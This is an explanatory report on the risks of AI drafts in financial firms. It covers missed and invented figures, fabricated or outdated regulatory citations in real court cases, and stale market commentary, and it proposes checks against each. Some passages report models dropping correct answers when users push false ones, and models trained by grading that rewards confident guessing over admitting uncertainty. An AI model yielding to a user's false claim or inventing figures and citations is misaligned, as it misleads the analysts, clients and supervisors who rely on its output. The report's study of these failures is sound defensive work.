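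In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's work. The two lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A high benchmark score is therefore a weak reason for a firm to check drafts less. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involve judgement. If that pattern holds, a model should be more useful for extracting a company's figures than for judging whether its dividend is safe.

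Epoch's tasks weren't financial, so a bank can't apply these scores directly to its own memos. Epoch's experience with charts is probably a better guide to how acceptance will spread. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A brokerage firm could likewise let AI make the charts in a research note long before it lets AI make the recommendation.

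### How advisory use becomes binding

An analyst can come to rely on the model's summaries, much as the busy loan officer did. If she has checked 40 of them against the original filings and found no mistakes, she has some reason to skip the next check. If she keeps skipping checks, the firm ends up relying on the model's unchecked summaries, and nobody notices the missing leases. Experiments on automation bias examine how often reviewers defer in this way.

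An analyst can also adopt a draft's conclusion before she has thought about it. If the draft opens by describing the dividend as comfortable, she may improve the wording without reconsidering the main point. The risk is greater with money-laundering alerts, because a draft that begins by calling the transfers consistent with the customer's business is in effect a recommendation to close the case. A firm can reduce this risk by having the model list the transfers and relevant facts and leave the conclusion blank for the investigator.

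Deadlines can have the same effect even on careful staff. Suppose a research note used to take the analyst an eight-hour day, but she can properly check and rewrite an AI draft in three hours, so she could finish two a day. If her manager sees that the drafts arrive in ten minutes and asks for four, she has two hours for each. She will probably take the missing hour from the checking, because her manager and clients will notice an unfinished note much sooner than an unread cash flow statement. The richer reports that Xue and colleagues observed would add to the pressure, since each extra source is another document to read.

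The firm's inventory would still list the tool as advisory. A manager could check whether it really is by picking a few published notes and asking the analysts who wrote them to explain, without looking at the draft, where the main figures came from and what would change the conclusion. An analyst who did the work can answer in a few minutes.

Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium raised a similar concern in October 2025. According to the minutes, they discussed how overreliance on language models to summarise documents or research, without human accountability, could threaten accuracy and integrity. These were members' views, not Bank policy, and the minutes contain no example of harm.

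Firms can reply that they already have simple ways to keep people accountable, such as requiring a link from each factual statement to its supporting passage and a named author who answers for the whole document. The links let reviewers check a document much faster and spot claims that have no source. But they wouldn't have helped reviewers find the supermarket's leases, because the three linked figures were correct and the problem was in a line the model had left out.

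A named author has a reason to look for such omissions, since she will have to explain the note if it is wrong. But she still needs an hour to read the accounts. A firm that wants authors to take responsibility for AI drafts should therefore let them hold back a note until they have finished checking it, even if a competitor publishes first.

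## Fabricated and miscalculated figures

The model took correct figures from the supermarket's accounts but left out a line, which caused the analyst's problem. A model can also get the figures themselves wrong. It can give a company's revenue to the nearest million without having read the accounts, or it can read them and take the figure from last year's column. These errors look the same on the page but have different causes, so a tool that removes one may not remove the other. A firm therefore needs to know which errors its controls address.

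### How a wrong figure arises

Suppose an engineering company's revenue rose from $4,812 million last year to $5,140 million this year. If an analyst asks for this year's revenue, a model without access to the annual report may invent a plausible figure, such as $5,090 million.

A model given a company's financial report can still copy the wrong number. It may take last year's figure from the next column, a division's revenue from a few rows up, or, if a search returned the wrong accounts, a figure for a subsidiary with a similar name. Because these figures appear in real documents, they are harder to doubt than invented ones.

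Models also make errors with units. Companies usually print "in millions" once, at the top of a table, and a model that ignores the heading reports revenue of $5,140 million as $5,140. In *FAITH*, a test on company accounts, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that correcting this error alone would have raised the accuracy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B from 37.0% to 57.7%. An analyst would notice that $5,140 is too low for a large company, but a program that loads the figure into a regulatory report might not.

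A model can also use correct inputs in the wrong formula. In one FAITH question, a property fund bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied the two numbers and put the fund's investment at $55.9 million. The correct figure was $20.2 million, because the venture had borrowed much of the price and the fund paid only its share of the rest. Both models had a table that showed the mortgage.

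Sometimes a model's error comes from the user. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) had models answer questions about company filings, then sent a second message that rejected the answer and proposed a false one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 87% to 45%, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 87%, so a firm can test for this weakness before choosing a model. Accuracy often fell further when the false belief appeared in background information about the user. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83% to 24%, and recovered only to 61% when a second model filtered the background first. An assistant that stores an analyst's past opinions holds this kind of information.

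The hardest error to catch may be a correct number used to answer the wrong question. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked models for the net inflow into a category of Indian mutual funds (the money investors put in minus the money they took out). They gave the models only a field named "growth", which held the month's change in the funds' total assets. GPT-4.1 reported that change as a net inflow of about 850 billion rupees, 2.9 times the true net inflow.

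When given one vaguely labelled record like this, seven of eight models were wrong in 69–90% of their answers. The eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 30% (38 of 126) and mostly pointed out the gap or asked a question. Yadav and colleagues designed the questions to provoke the error and told the models to use any data provided, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

### What retrieval, calculators and structured data fix

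Retrieval gives the model the source document. A calculation tool lets the model write a formula, which ordinary software then works out. Structured data stores each figure in a labelled field with its company, period and unit, so the model can look up this year's revenue directly instead of finding it on a page. The table shows the expected effect of each remedy, based on how it works.

| Error | Retrieval | Calculation tool | Structured data |
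|---|---|---|---|
| Figure invented from memory | Helps if the search finds the right document | No effect | Helps if the database holds the figure |
| Wrong row, period or company | Can introduce the error | No effect | Helps if the labels are clear |
| Misread units | Little effect | No effect | Helps if the unit is stored with the number |
| Slip in arithmetic | No effect | Fixes it | No effect |
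| Wrong formula | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the database holds the finished ratio |
| False figure from the user | Helps if the model checks the figure | No effect | Helps if the model checks the figure |
| Right number for a different question | No effect | No effect | Helps if the right field is present and clearly named |

The last row reflects another result from Yadav and colleagues, in which three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when they had only the vague record, but 7 out of 126 when they had every candidate figure with a clear label. Clear labels aren't enough if the right figure is missing. Three small models still mislabelled a change in assets as a net inflow even after the field had been given an accurate name.

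Calculators have removed most of AI models' arithmetic slips, but the final numbers are still unreliable. The *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, tests AI agents on building financial workbooks that would take an expert at least five hours. When Claude Fable 5.1 built them from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, but its result will still be wrong if one of those cells contains a wrong value.

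*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ten agents working on 928 research tasks by finance professionals. Most agents scored about the same on calculation once they had found the right sources and chosen the right definitions. Most of the remaining gap between strong and weak models came from finding the figures and deciding what they meant. A firm whose model already has a calculator will therefore probably gain more from better data than from a better calculator.

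### Two growth rates from the same accounts

The engineering company's revenue rose by $328 million. The growth rate is that increase divided by the earlier year's revenue, 328 ÷ 4,812, or 6.8%. If a model divides by the later year's revenue instead, it gets 328 ÷ 5,140, or 6.4%. Both rates are ordinary for a large company, so even a reader who knows the business would have no reason to prefer one.

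A reviewer can catch the error by applying the growth rate to the earlier year's revenue. Growth of 6.4% on $4,812 million gives $5,120 million, which is $20 million short of the reported $5,140 million. Growth of 6.8% gives $5,139 million, and rounding explains the last million. Links to the source don't reveal the error, because both revenue figures match the accounts. Rerunning the model's formula doesn't reveal it either, because the software will divide by 5,140 again and get 6.4%.

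A firm can automate this check by calculating growth with its own formula and comparing the result with the model's figure. The formula must come from the firm, or at least from a source other than the answer being checked.

The mistake is easier to miss when growth is modest. If revenue had doubled, using the wrong denominator would give 50% growth instead of 100%, and almost anyone would notice. Here the gap is only 0.4 percentage points, but the company could still miss out on a lower interest rate if its loan agreement requires revenue growth of at least 6.5%.

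### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why a model gives a number when it has no basis for one. Part of the cause is its initial training on text. A model can learn that a large engineering company's revenue is usually in the billions, but no general pattern reveals whether a particular company earned $4,812 million or $4,821 million. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones, some errors follow from the statistics alone.

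Grading then encourages the model to answer anyway. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing each of 100 figures correctly. Guessing earns about 20 points and produces about 80 wrong figures, while answering "I don't know" every time earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

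The incentive changes if wrong answers lose points. If p is the chance that an answer is right and k is the points lost for a wrong answer, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is above k ÷ (1 + k). If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses three points, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the best-known benchmarks score uncertain answers, because they expect extra hallucination tests to have little effect while those benchmarks still reward guessing.

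Finance tests can also favor guessing over leaving an answer blank. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) gives zero both to an answer that gets an essential fact wrong and to a task with no answer by the deadline, so guessing can't lower a model's score. A bank choosing a model can score the test differently, for instance by deducting three points for each wrong figure and none for a blank.

Human feedback may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

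Invented figures are not inevitable in a bank's reports, because the bank can block any figure that has no source. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, but this doesn't rule out such a check. The paper also cites evidence that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice questions.

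### What recent tests measured

In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time on FinanceBench, an early test of 10,231 questions about listed companies, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). That figure includes refusals, which are fairly safe, unlike wrong answers. By April 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured 89% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.5 and 87% for GPT-5.2. The setups may differ, and some of the improvement could come from training data that included the answers, since 150 of the questions are public.

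FAITH measures how well a model reads and combines figures on pages it is given. Zhang and colleagues masked 2,406 figures in the annual reports of 453 large American companies and asked models to restore them from the tables and nearby text. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. The paper also gives error rates of 10–20% for the best models on the most complex calculations, but only ten figures required them, too few to establish a rate. Gemini got nine of the ten right and Claude eight.

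In newer tests, the model must also find the documents. Finance Agent v2 tests models on 450 unpublished questions, set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, and gives them a calculator, web search and access to American company filings. In the June 2026 results, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.9%. Every model answered fewer than 46% of the questions perfectly. The best scores were above 70% for analysing company earnings but no higher than 23% for building financial models and for comparing past takeovers. The results predate the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

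The scores on BigFinanceBench were similar. The best agent earned 58.8% of the points, and no agent reached 45% on final answers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores, which were almost equal.

In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) consider simple data extraction largely solved and test a wider range of investment research with 220 questions. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the requirements, and a system from Samaya AI, which built the test, met 56.0%. Even the best systems met only 33% when they had to search the market for companies that fit a description.

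In the most recent of these results, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.7% on the Excel workbooks, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.7%. Nearly all models did best at summarising data they were given, where a mistake stays in one place, and worst at valuing companies and modelling debt-funded buyouts, where a wrong figure near the start affects everything calculated from it.

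### From a benchmark score to an error rate

Wang and colleagues accepted a question only if their own company's agent and at least one other leading system had failed it, so a system that scores 58% should get fewer than 42% of the figures wrong in a bank's ordinary reports. They also warn that the scores don't show that a system is ready for financial decisions. FAITH probably overstates how well models would do in ordinary work, because it supplies the right pages and includes only figures that three models all classed as answerable. Those three models were also its top scorers.

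A model can lose marks without giving a wrong number. One question in Finance Agent v2 asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. In the answer that Vals AI published, the model gives the share of premiums spent on medical costs in each year and explains that local plans owed rebates in both years, although the company as a whole did not. It lost marks because the marking scheme expected a statement that Centene owed no rebate in either year, though a careful reader might prefer the model's answer.

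The tests also leave out much of what happens in a firm. BigFinanceBench doesn't let agents use private databases or ask the client what a question means, and it relies mostly on English-language documents from US-listed companies. *K-FinHallu* (2026) covers part of the gap with conversations about Korean finance, in which a later question can depend on an earlier one.

A firm also has to decide whether to measure accuracy per figure or per note. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each figure in a research note right and its errors are unrelated, a note with 40 figures has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

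A firm can estimate its own error rate by having staff trace a random sample of figures from real work to the accounts. If 300 figures contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be close to that. The sample should include both routine and difficult figures, and the firm should repeat the check when the supplier changes the model.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often AI gets figures wrong. *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) recounts the best-known one, a Microsoft demonstration in which Bing AI gave false information about the earnings reports of the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. Microsoft had chosen the examples for a public launch, and anyone could check the answers against the earnings reports. Well-documented cases in client reports or regulatory filings are much harder to find. That may be partly because firms correct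 many mistakes before publication, and a firm that corrects one later may not say that AI caused it.

### Checks on figures

The first check is to recompute every calculated figure in code, using the firm's own formulas. This catches both arithmetic errors and made-up results, such as a 6.4% growth rate the model never calculated, and takes almost no effort once someone has coded the formulas. It doesn't check whether the inputs are right. If the model used a division's revenue instead of the whole company's, the code will correctly calculate the division's growth, but the report will still give the wrong figure for the company.

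The second check links each figure to a cell in the source. Software can open the cell and confirm that the numbers match, which catches most invented figures. It should also compare the company, period, unit and row label, because a number can match a cell and still be used wrongly. For example, $4,812 million appears in the right table but is not this year's revenue. A calculated figure needs links to all its inputs. A link can't show that the source is the latest one, because it could point to a superseded report.

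Reconciling totals catches some errors that links miss. Suppose the engineering company has three divisions with revenue of $2,900 million, $1,640 million and $600 million, totaling $5,140 million. If the model takes last year's $1,540 million for the second division, the sum is $100 million short. The check fails if two errors cancel out, or if the model misreads the units of the whole table, because the wrong numbers still add up. Flagging any figure more than ten times larger or smaller than last year's would catch most unit errors.

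Finally, the firm can have its software refuse any figure without a source. Guessing then no longer helps, because the software accepts only a supported number or a blank. But a model can also produce a false source. Zhang and colleagues observed in FrontierFinance that models that opened web addresses from memory, without searching first, hit significantly more broken or wrong ones. The software therefore has to open each source and confirm that the number is there. Legal references need the same check, although a rule's wording is harder to match than a number.

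A firm can also ask a second model whether the source supports the answer. The 2025 benchmark PHANTOM tests how well models do this. It uses true and false answers about American company filings and places the relevant passage in up to 30,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of real text. Its false answers are on average more than twice as long as its true ones, so a model could score well partly by judging short answers to be true.

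Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used PHANTOM's material to generate nine kinds of false answer. Their first detector missed 6.8% of the false numbers but 38.2% of the reasoning errors, so it would catch a changed figure more reliably than a wrong argument built on correct figures. An improved version caught 98.9% of the false numbers and was right about 95.6% of all answers. However, its instructions let it compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank wouldn't have.

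About 89% of the answers in that test were false, so a program that flagged everything would have beaten the first detector's overall score of 80.2%. In a firm, most figures should be right, so false alarms matter much more. If 2% of 10,000 figures are wrong, a detector that catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones raises 190 justified alerts and 490 false ones. Staff who find that most alerts are false may stop reading them carefully.

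A correct number that answers a different question can pass all these checks. Yadav and colleagues found that an AI judge caught mislabelled figures only when it had a description of what each field measured, and it still accepted answers that relied on a different reading of the question without saying so. They had more success with a prompt that made a model state what the question meant and what each field measured before answering. The prompt reduced wrong answers mostly because it led the model to ask the user what they meant. An analyst can reply in a few seconds, but an agent that processes files overnight has nobody to ask, so the firm has to define each measure before the agent starts.

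## Invented regulatory citations

When a language model lacks the correct answer, it may make up a rule number as easily as a revenue figure. Suppose a payment firm asks an assistant how long it must keep the records of a customer's identity check. Rule 12.3 of the firm's regulatory rulebook requires it to keep them for five years after the customer leaves.

The assistant can get a citation wrong in four ways. It can cite a rule that doesn't exist, such as Rule 12.9 when the chapter ends at Rule 12.7. It can misstate a real rule, for example by citing Rule 12.3 but wrongly telling the firm to keep the records for five years after the check. It can cite a rule that doesn't apply to the firm, such as Rule 7.3, which sets a different period for banks, or a rule from another country. Or it can cite an old version of a rule, such as the version of Rule 12.3 that set the period at seven years until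 the regulator shortened it in June.

The misreading of Rule 12.3 is the hardest to catch. The rule exists, is current, applies to the firm and contains the words "five years", so a compliance officer who follows the link will see roughly what she expects. But a firm that acted on the answer would delete the records of a customer who joined six years ago and still uses its services. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes the same problem in court filings. A real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a search in KeyCite, a tool that checks the status of cases, and a quick skim may confirm only that the case concerns a related area of law.

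A false quotation makes a misreading more convincing. Hull & Hull's *Real Authorities, Inaccurate Quotations* (2026) discusses a dispute involving an Ontario property company, in which one side's written argument contained passages that its opponents suspected were AI hallucinations. Canadian Lawyer reported that the argument correctly cited real decisions but attributed seven quotations to them that they didn't contain. The footnotes gave no paragraph numbers, which would have shown readers where to look for the quoted words.

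Numbered rulebooks invite these errors because the numbers mean nothing by themselves, so 12.4 is as plausible a guess as 12.3. Provisions in different chapters also often have nearly the same wording but different scope or exemptions, according to *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026). Software flagged 139 pairs of the paper's test and training questions as near-duplicates, but on inspection these were separate obligations in similar words, such as stress tests for liquidity risk that appear under several rules.

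### A memo that cites withdrawn guidance

Suppose an American bank with $20 billion in assets asks a generative AI model for a memo on validating the software that monitors its customers for money laundering. The model writes that the bank must follow SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk management, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. Both citations were valid until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued new guidance and rescinded both documents, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

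The memo would look convincing to anyone who had worked in banking before that date. Banks and their advisers wrote about the 2011 guidance for 15 years, so a model's training data probably contains far more text that treats it as current than as withdrawn. A search may also return older articles. If the officer finds a copy of SR 11-7, its text may well match the memo's claims exactly.

The bank could program its software to block any mention of SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for the guidance, but the filter would miss the numbers the other two regulators gave the same guidance. These are Bulletin 2011-12 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and FIL-22-2017 at the FDIC. The replacement also has separate numbers, SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

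Putting the new number into the old memo doesn't necessarily correct it either. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so this bank has to consider how far to follow it. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* describes the guidance as "applicable to" banks above that size, which makes the threshold sound like a firm boundary. A model relying on this summary could generate advice to ignore the guidance altogether. If the memo were about a customer chatbot, SR 26-2 would be the wrong source because it excludes generative AI.

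### What tests have measured

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), the best-known test of AI legal research tools, covered products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The products used retrieval, which some suppliers had advertised as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source didn't support it, so these rates don't measure how often the tools invented citations.

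The test is old, so its figures are a poor guide to how often today's products fail, but they are still cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quoted them in June as evidence that research systems with retrieval hallucinate. Newer products haven't eliminated the problem. A database of court decisions kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin includes an April 2026 California case in which Protégé, a Lexis assistant, was named as the tool behind three invented cases. The court fined the lawyer $2,500.

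*RIRAG* (2024) introduced ObliQA, a set of questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, an international financial centre. Of its 22,295 training questions, 16,946 (76%) rely on a single passage and the rest need two to six. A tool that finds only one correct passage can therefore give a compliance officer an incomplete answer, for example by stating a duty without its exemption.

Deußer and colleagues used ObliQA to test how well software finds the right passage among 13,705. A keyword search put it in the top ten results 68% of the time, and their best method raised this to 77%. In nearly a quarter of searches, the model would still have had to answer without a passage it needed. The same method reached 92% on questions about Australian case law. Those questions name the case or law they are about, whereas the Abu Dhabi questions ask what a type of firm must do, and several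 provisions may apply. An employee can probably help the search by naming the rule, if she knows it.

The researchers then gave two small models the questions without any passages. The answers read like regulatory prose, but they misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing. They scored almost as well as answers based on retrieved passages. The scoring method measures how far the passages support an answer (E), how far they contradict it (C) and how many of the obligations in the passages it covers (O), and combines them as (E − C + O + 1) ÷ 3. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

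| | Support (E) | Contradiction (C) | Coverage (O) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Without passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |

Without the retrieved passages, the model covered far fewer obligations, but it also contradicted the rules less, because vague answers make few claims that could conflict with them. These effects nearly cancelled out in the totals, so a bank that compared only those would conclude that retrieval hardly mattered. Banks should therefore ask suppliers for separate results on whether each citation is real and whether it supports the answer.

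Deußer and colleagues tested models small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, which keeps confidential questions in-house. The largest current models should do better, but recent tests of them on financial rules are scarce. The benchmark *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (September 2026) tests whether models pick the right set of rules. Each question has four possible answers, one correct under Western financial standards and another under Islamic ones. Cues about which system applied exposed gaps in the models' knowledge instead of closing them. A firm that tells its assistant which country's rules to use should still check the rules the assistant cites.

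### A taxpayer, a consultancy and a tribunal

In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber appealed against a £3,265 penalty from the British tax authority for failing to notify it of a capital gains tax liability. She gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won with a reasonable excuse. All nine were invented, according to Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal*. Harber said the cases came from a friend in a solicitor's office, and the judge accepted that she didn't know they were fake.

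The summaries kept repeating the same phrases, and six of the nine used the American spelling "favor", the Law Gazette reported. The tax authority's representative also noticed that one resembled a real case from 2018, but with a different year and a win for the taxpayer, who had lost the real case. A newer model would probably leave fewer such clues that the cases were false. Looking up each case would have exposed them however well the model wrote, but Harber didn't know that the public could search for judgments online. She would have lost even without the false cases, according to The Independent's *Woman who used nine 'fabricated' AI cases in court loses appeal*, though the judge added that citing them was not harmless.

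Australia's employment department paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind automatic penalties for jobseekers. The first version of the report, dated 4 July 2025, contained three academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to a partial refund.

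Neither Deloitte nor the department (DEWR) appears to have caught the errors before publication. Correspondence released by DEWR shows that a welfare academic noticed them and a journalist raised them with the department. The erroneous references included a book on the Australian welfare agency attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar. A specialist would know whether Crawford had written such a book, but the title, publisher and page number would look plausible to a general reader.

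The department published a new version of the report in October that deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, and replaced it again on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026). False references give readers reason to doubt everything in a report that they can't check themselves, even though they don't prove its findings wrong. A bank that sent its supervisor a report with invented rules would face similar doubts about its figures.

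The 2026 case closest to financial regulation involved Jammu and Kashmir Bank and the insolvency of Essel Infraprojects. An Indian tribunal cited earlier Supreme Court judgments in its order admitting the company to insolvency proceedings. Of the six disputed citations, three were to invented cases and two attributed invented paragraphs to real ones, according to TaxGuru. Raw Law reported that the bank told the Supreme Court that the citations came from the tribunal's own research, not from the bank's lawyers.

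The appeal tribunal had upheld the order, relying on several of the first tribunal's citations, so a second review by qualified people added little protection. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India set aside both decisions and called for "a human in the loop at every stage". Both tribunals already had people making the decisions, but those people had not checked the sources.

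Financial firms can also receive false citations from customers. South Africa's National Financial Ombud Scheme, which handles complaints against financial firms, now gets AI-written complaints of 150 or 200 pages with many inaccurate references to laws and cases, according to iAfrica. A firm can't dismiss such a complaint just because its citations are false, since the customer may still have a good case. Someone has to find the actual grievance, and an AI summary of the complaint could repeat the false citations as fact.

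### What the court database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most are decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Quarterly cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

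Part of this fall may disappear as late cases are added. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025. More than 200 cases from before 2026 therefore seem to have been added after the year ended, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

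The type of error may be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court that said in February that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law. Invented cases still dominate in Canada, where Law360 Canada found 177 decisions up to June 2026 that dealt with AI misuse, 151 of which involved cases that didn't exist. That share may partly reflect what courts notice, since a judge can quickly confirm that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the argument.

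A bank can't use the database to estimate how often its own tools cite the wrong rule. The database gives no error rate because it doesn't count filings in which AI got every citation right. It also misses errors that no court noticed and errors in internal memos and regulatory reports that never reached a court. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

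Many of the people in these cases are also unlike a bank's compliance staff. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64 of 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and only 18 as involving lawyers or their teams. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so it doesn't show that AI caused every error. Still, the 18 entries involving lawyers or their teams show that professional training doesn't prevent the problem.

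### Checking a citation in four steps

For each citation, a firm can check whether the source exists, whether it is in force, whether it applies to the firm and whether the cited passage supports the claim. Software can do most of the checking on the first two points, which leaves a qualified reader more time for the other two.

Software can confirm that a source exists by extracting the citation and opening the document in the official rulebook or court register. This check would have caught all nine of Harber's invented cases, and staff need to look only at citations that the software can't find. A general web search is less reliable, because an invented case can appear in the articles and judgments that exposed it. Asking the model whether its citation is real is even less reliable, because it may generate a confident yes.

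To check whether a rule is in force, software needs the right date to check against and a list of current and withdrawn documents with their dates and all their reference numbers. If a bank reviews in December 2026 how it validated a model in 2025, SR 11-7 is the correct guidance to cite, because it was current when the bank did the work. A rule can also be published before its duties apply, as the EU AI Act was for lenders. Software can retrieve these dates, but a qualified reader should decide which one matters when the facts span a change in the rules.

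Software can filter out some rules that don't apply, such as other countries' rules and chapters for other types of firm, before the model searches. The payment firm's assistant could then no longer retrieve the bank rule. But a faulty filter can also hide the correct rule without anyone noticing. Some limits on a rule's scope are also too imprecise for a filter. A compliance officer has to judge what "most relevant" means for a $20 billion bank, and a firm licensed for payments may do other work that is covered by other rules.

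The last question takes the most expertise. Software can compare a quotation with its source word for word, which would have exposed the seven false quotations in Ontario and the invented paragraphs in India, but it can't check a paraphrase this way. A second model can flag a doubtful paraphrase, but such detectors have missed many errors of reasoning in financial text. The reader therefore has to read the rule itself, with its definitions, exceptions and cross-references, and should look closely at small words. The memo said that the bank "must" follow SR 11-7, but supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law, so the word was wrong even when the guidance was current.

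If a memo has 12 citations and a reviewer needs ten minutes to read each one, she will need two hours. If she has less time, she should start with the rules the firm will act on.

Even then, she has checked only the rules the memo cites. A memo can describe Rule 12.3 accurately and leave out a data protection rule that requires the firm to delete some of the same records sooner. To find such a gap, she needs to know the subject well or compare the memo with the firm's register of legal duties, compiled without the model's help.

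## Outdated market commentary

Market commentary can go out of date much faster than a rule. On 17 September 2024, an analyst could correctly write that the Federal Reserve was holding its policy rate at 5.25–5.50%, the highest in more than two decades, and that savers were earning good returns on cash. The next afternoon, the Fed cut the range to 4.75–5.00%, which made the statement about the rate false. A client with a $10 million floating-rate loan who then relied on it would have overestimated her yearly interest by about $50,000.

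Readers can't tell from the wording alone that market commentary is outdated. Commentary is usually in the present tense and uses words like "currently" and "latest", which readers take to mean the day they are reading. A language model writes in this style however old its information is. Someone who follows the market may notice that an invented figure looks odd, but she may well remember seeing a figure that was right last month and so not question it.

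Suppose a bank's assistant repeated the old rate on 19 September. The model may have answered from training data that ended before the cut. It may have searched the web and found an article from August, since a year's worth of articles gave the old rate and only a day's worth gave the new one. The bank's software may have stored Tuesday's answer and reused it on Thursday to save the cost of running the model again. Or the model may have had the wrong date, since a language model has no clock. Unless the software supplies the date, the model may treat the last months of its training data as the present and look up the wrong Fed meeting. A search tool can make up for old training data but not for a stored answer.

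### Stated and effective cutoffs

Suppliers often publish a training cutoff, but a model's knowledge of a particular source can be years older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various open models predicted the text of monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model predicts best. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff for Wikipedia was mid-2019.

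The cause was that collections of web pages contain many outdated versions, and the software that removes duplicates often misses pages that differ only slightly. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were from before 2023. Developers can counteract the effect of old copies. Models trained on the Pile, which included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, matched that date closely.

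The effective cutoffs for New York Times articles matched the stated ones. Newspapers mostly leave old articles unchanged, while Wikipedia's editors keep rewriting the same page. A stated cutoff is therefore probably more reliable for news events than for pages that firms rewrite in place, such as a fund's fact sheet or a table of deposit rates. Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now old, but most suppliers of leading models don't release their training data, so a bank can't check how many old copies of such pages the data contains.

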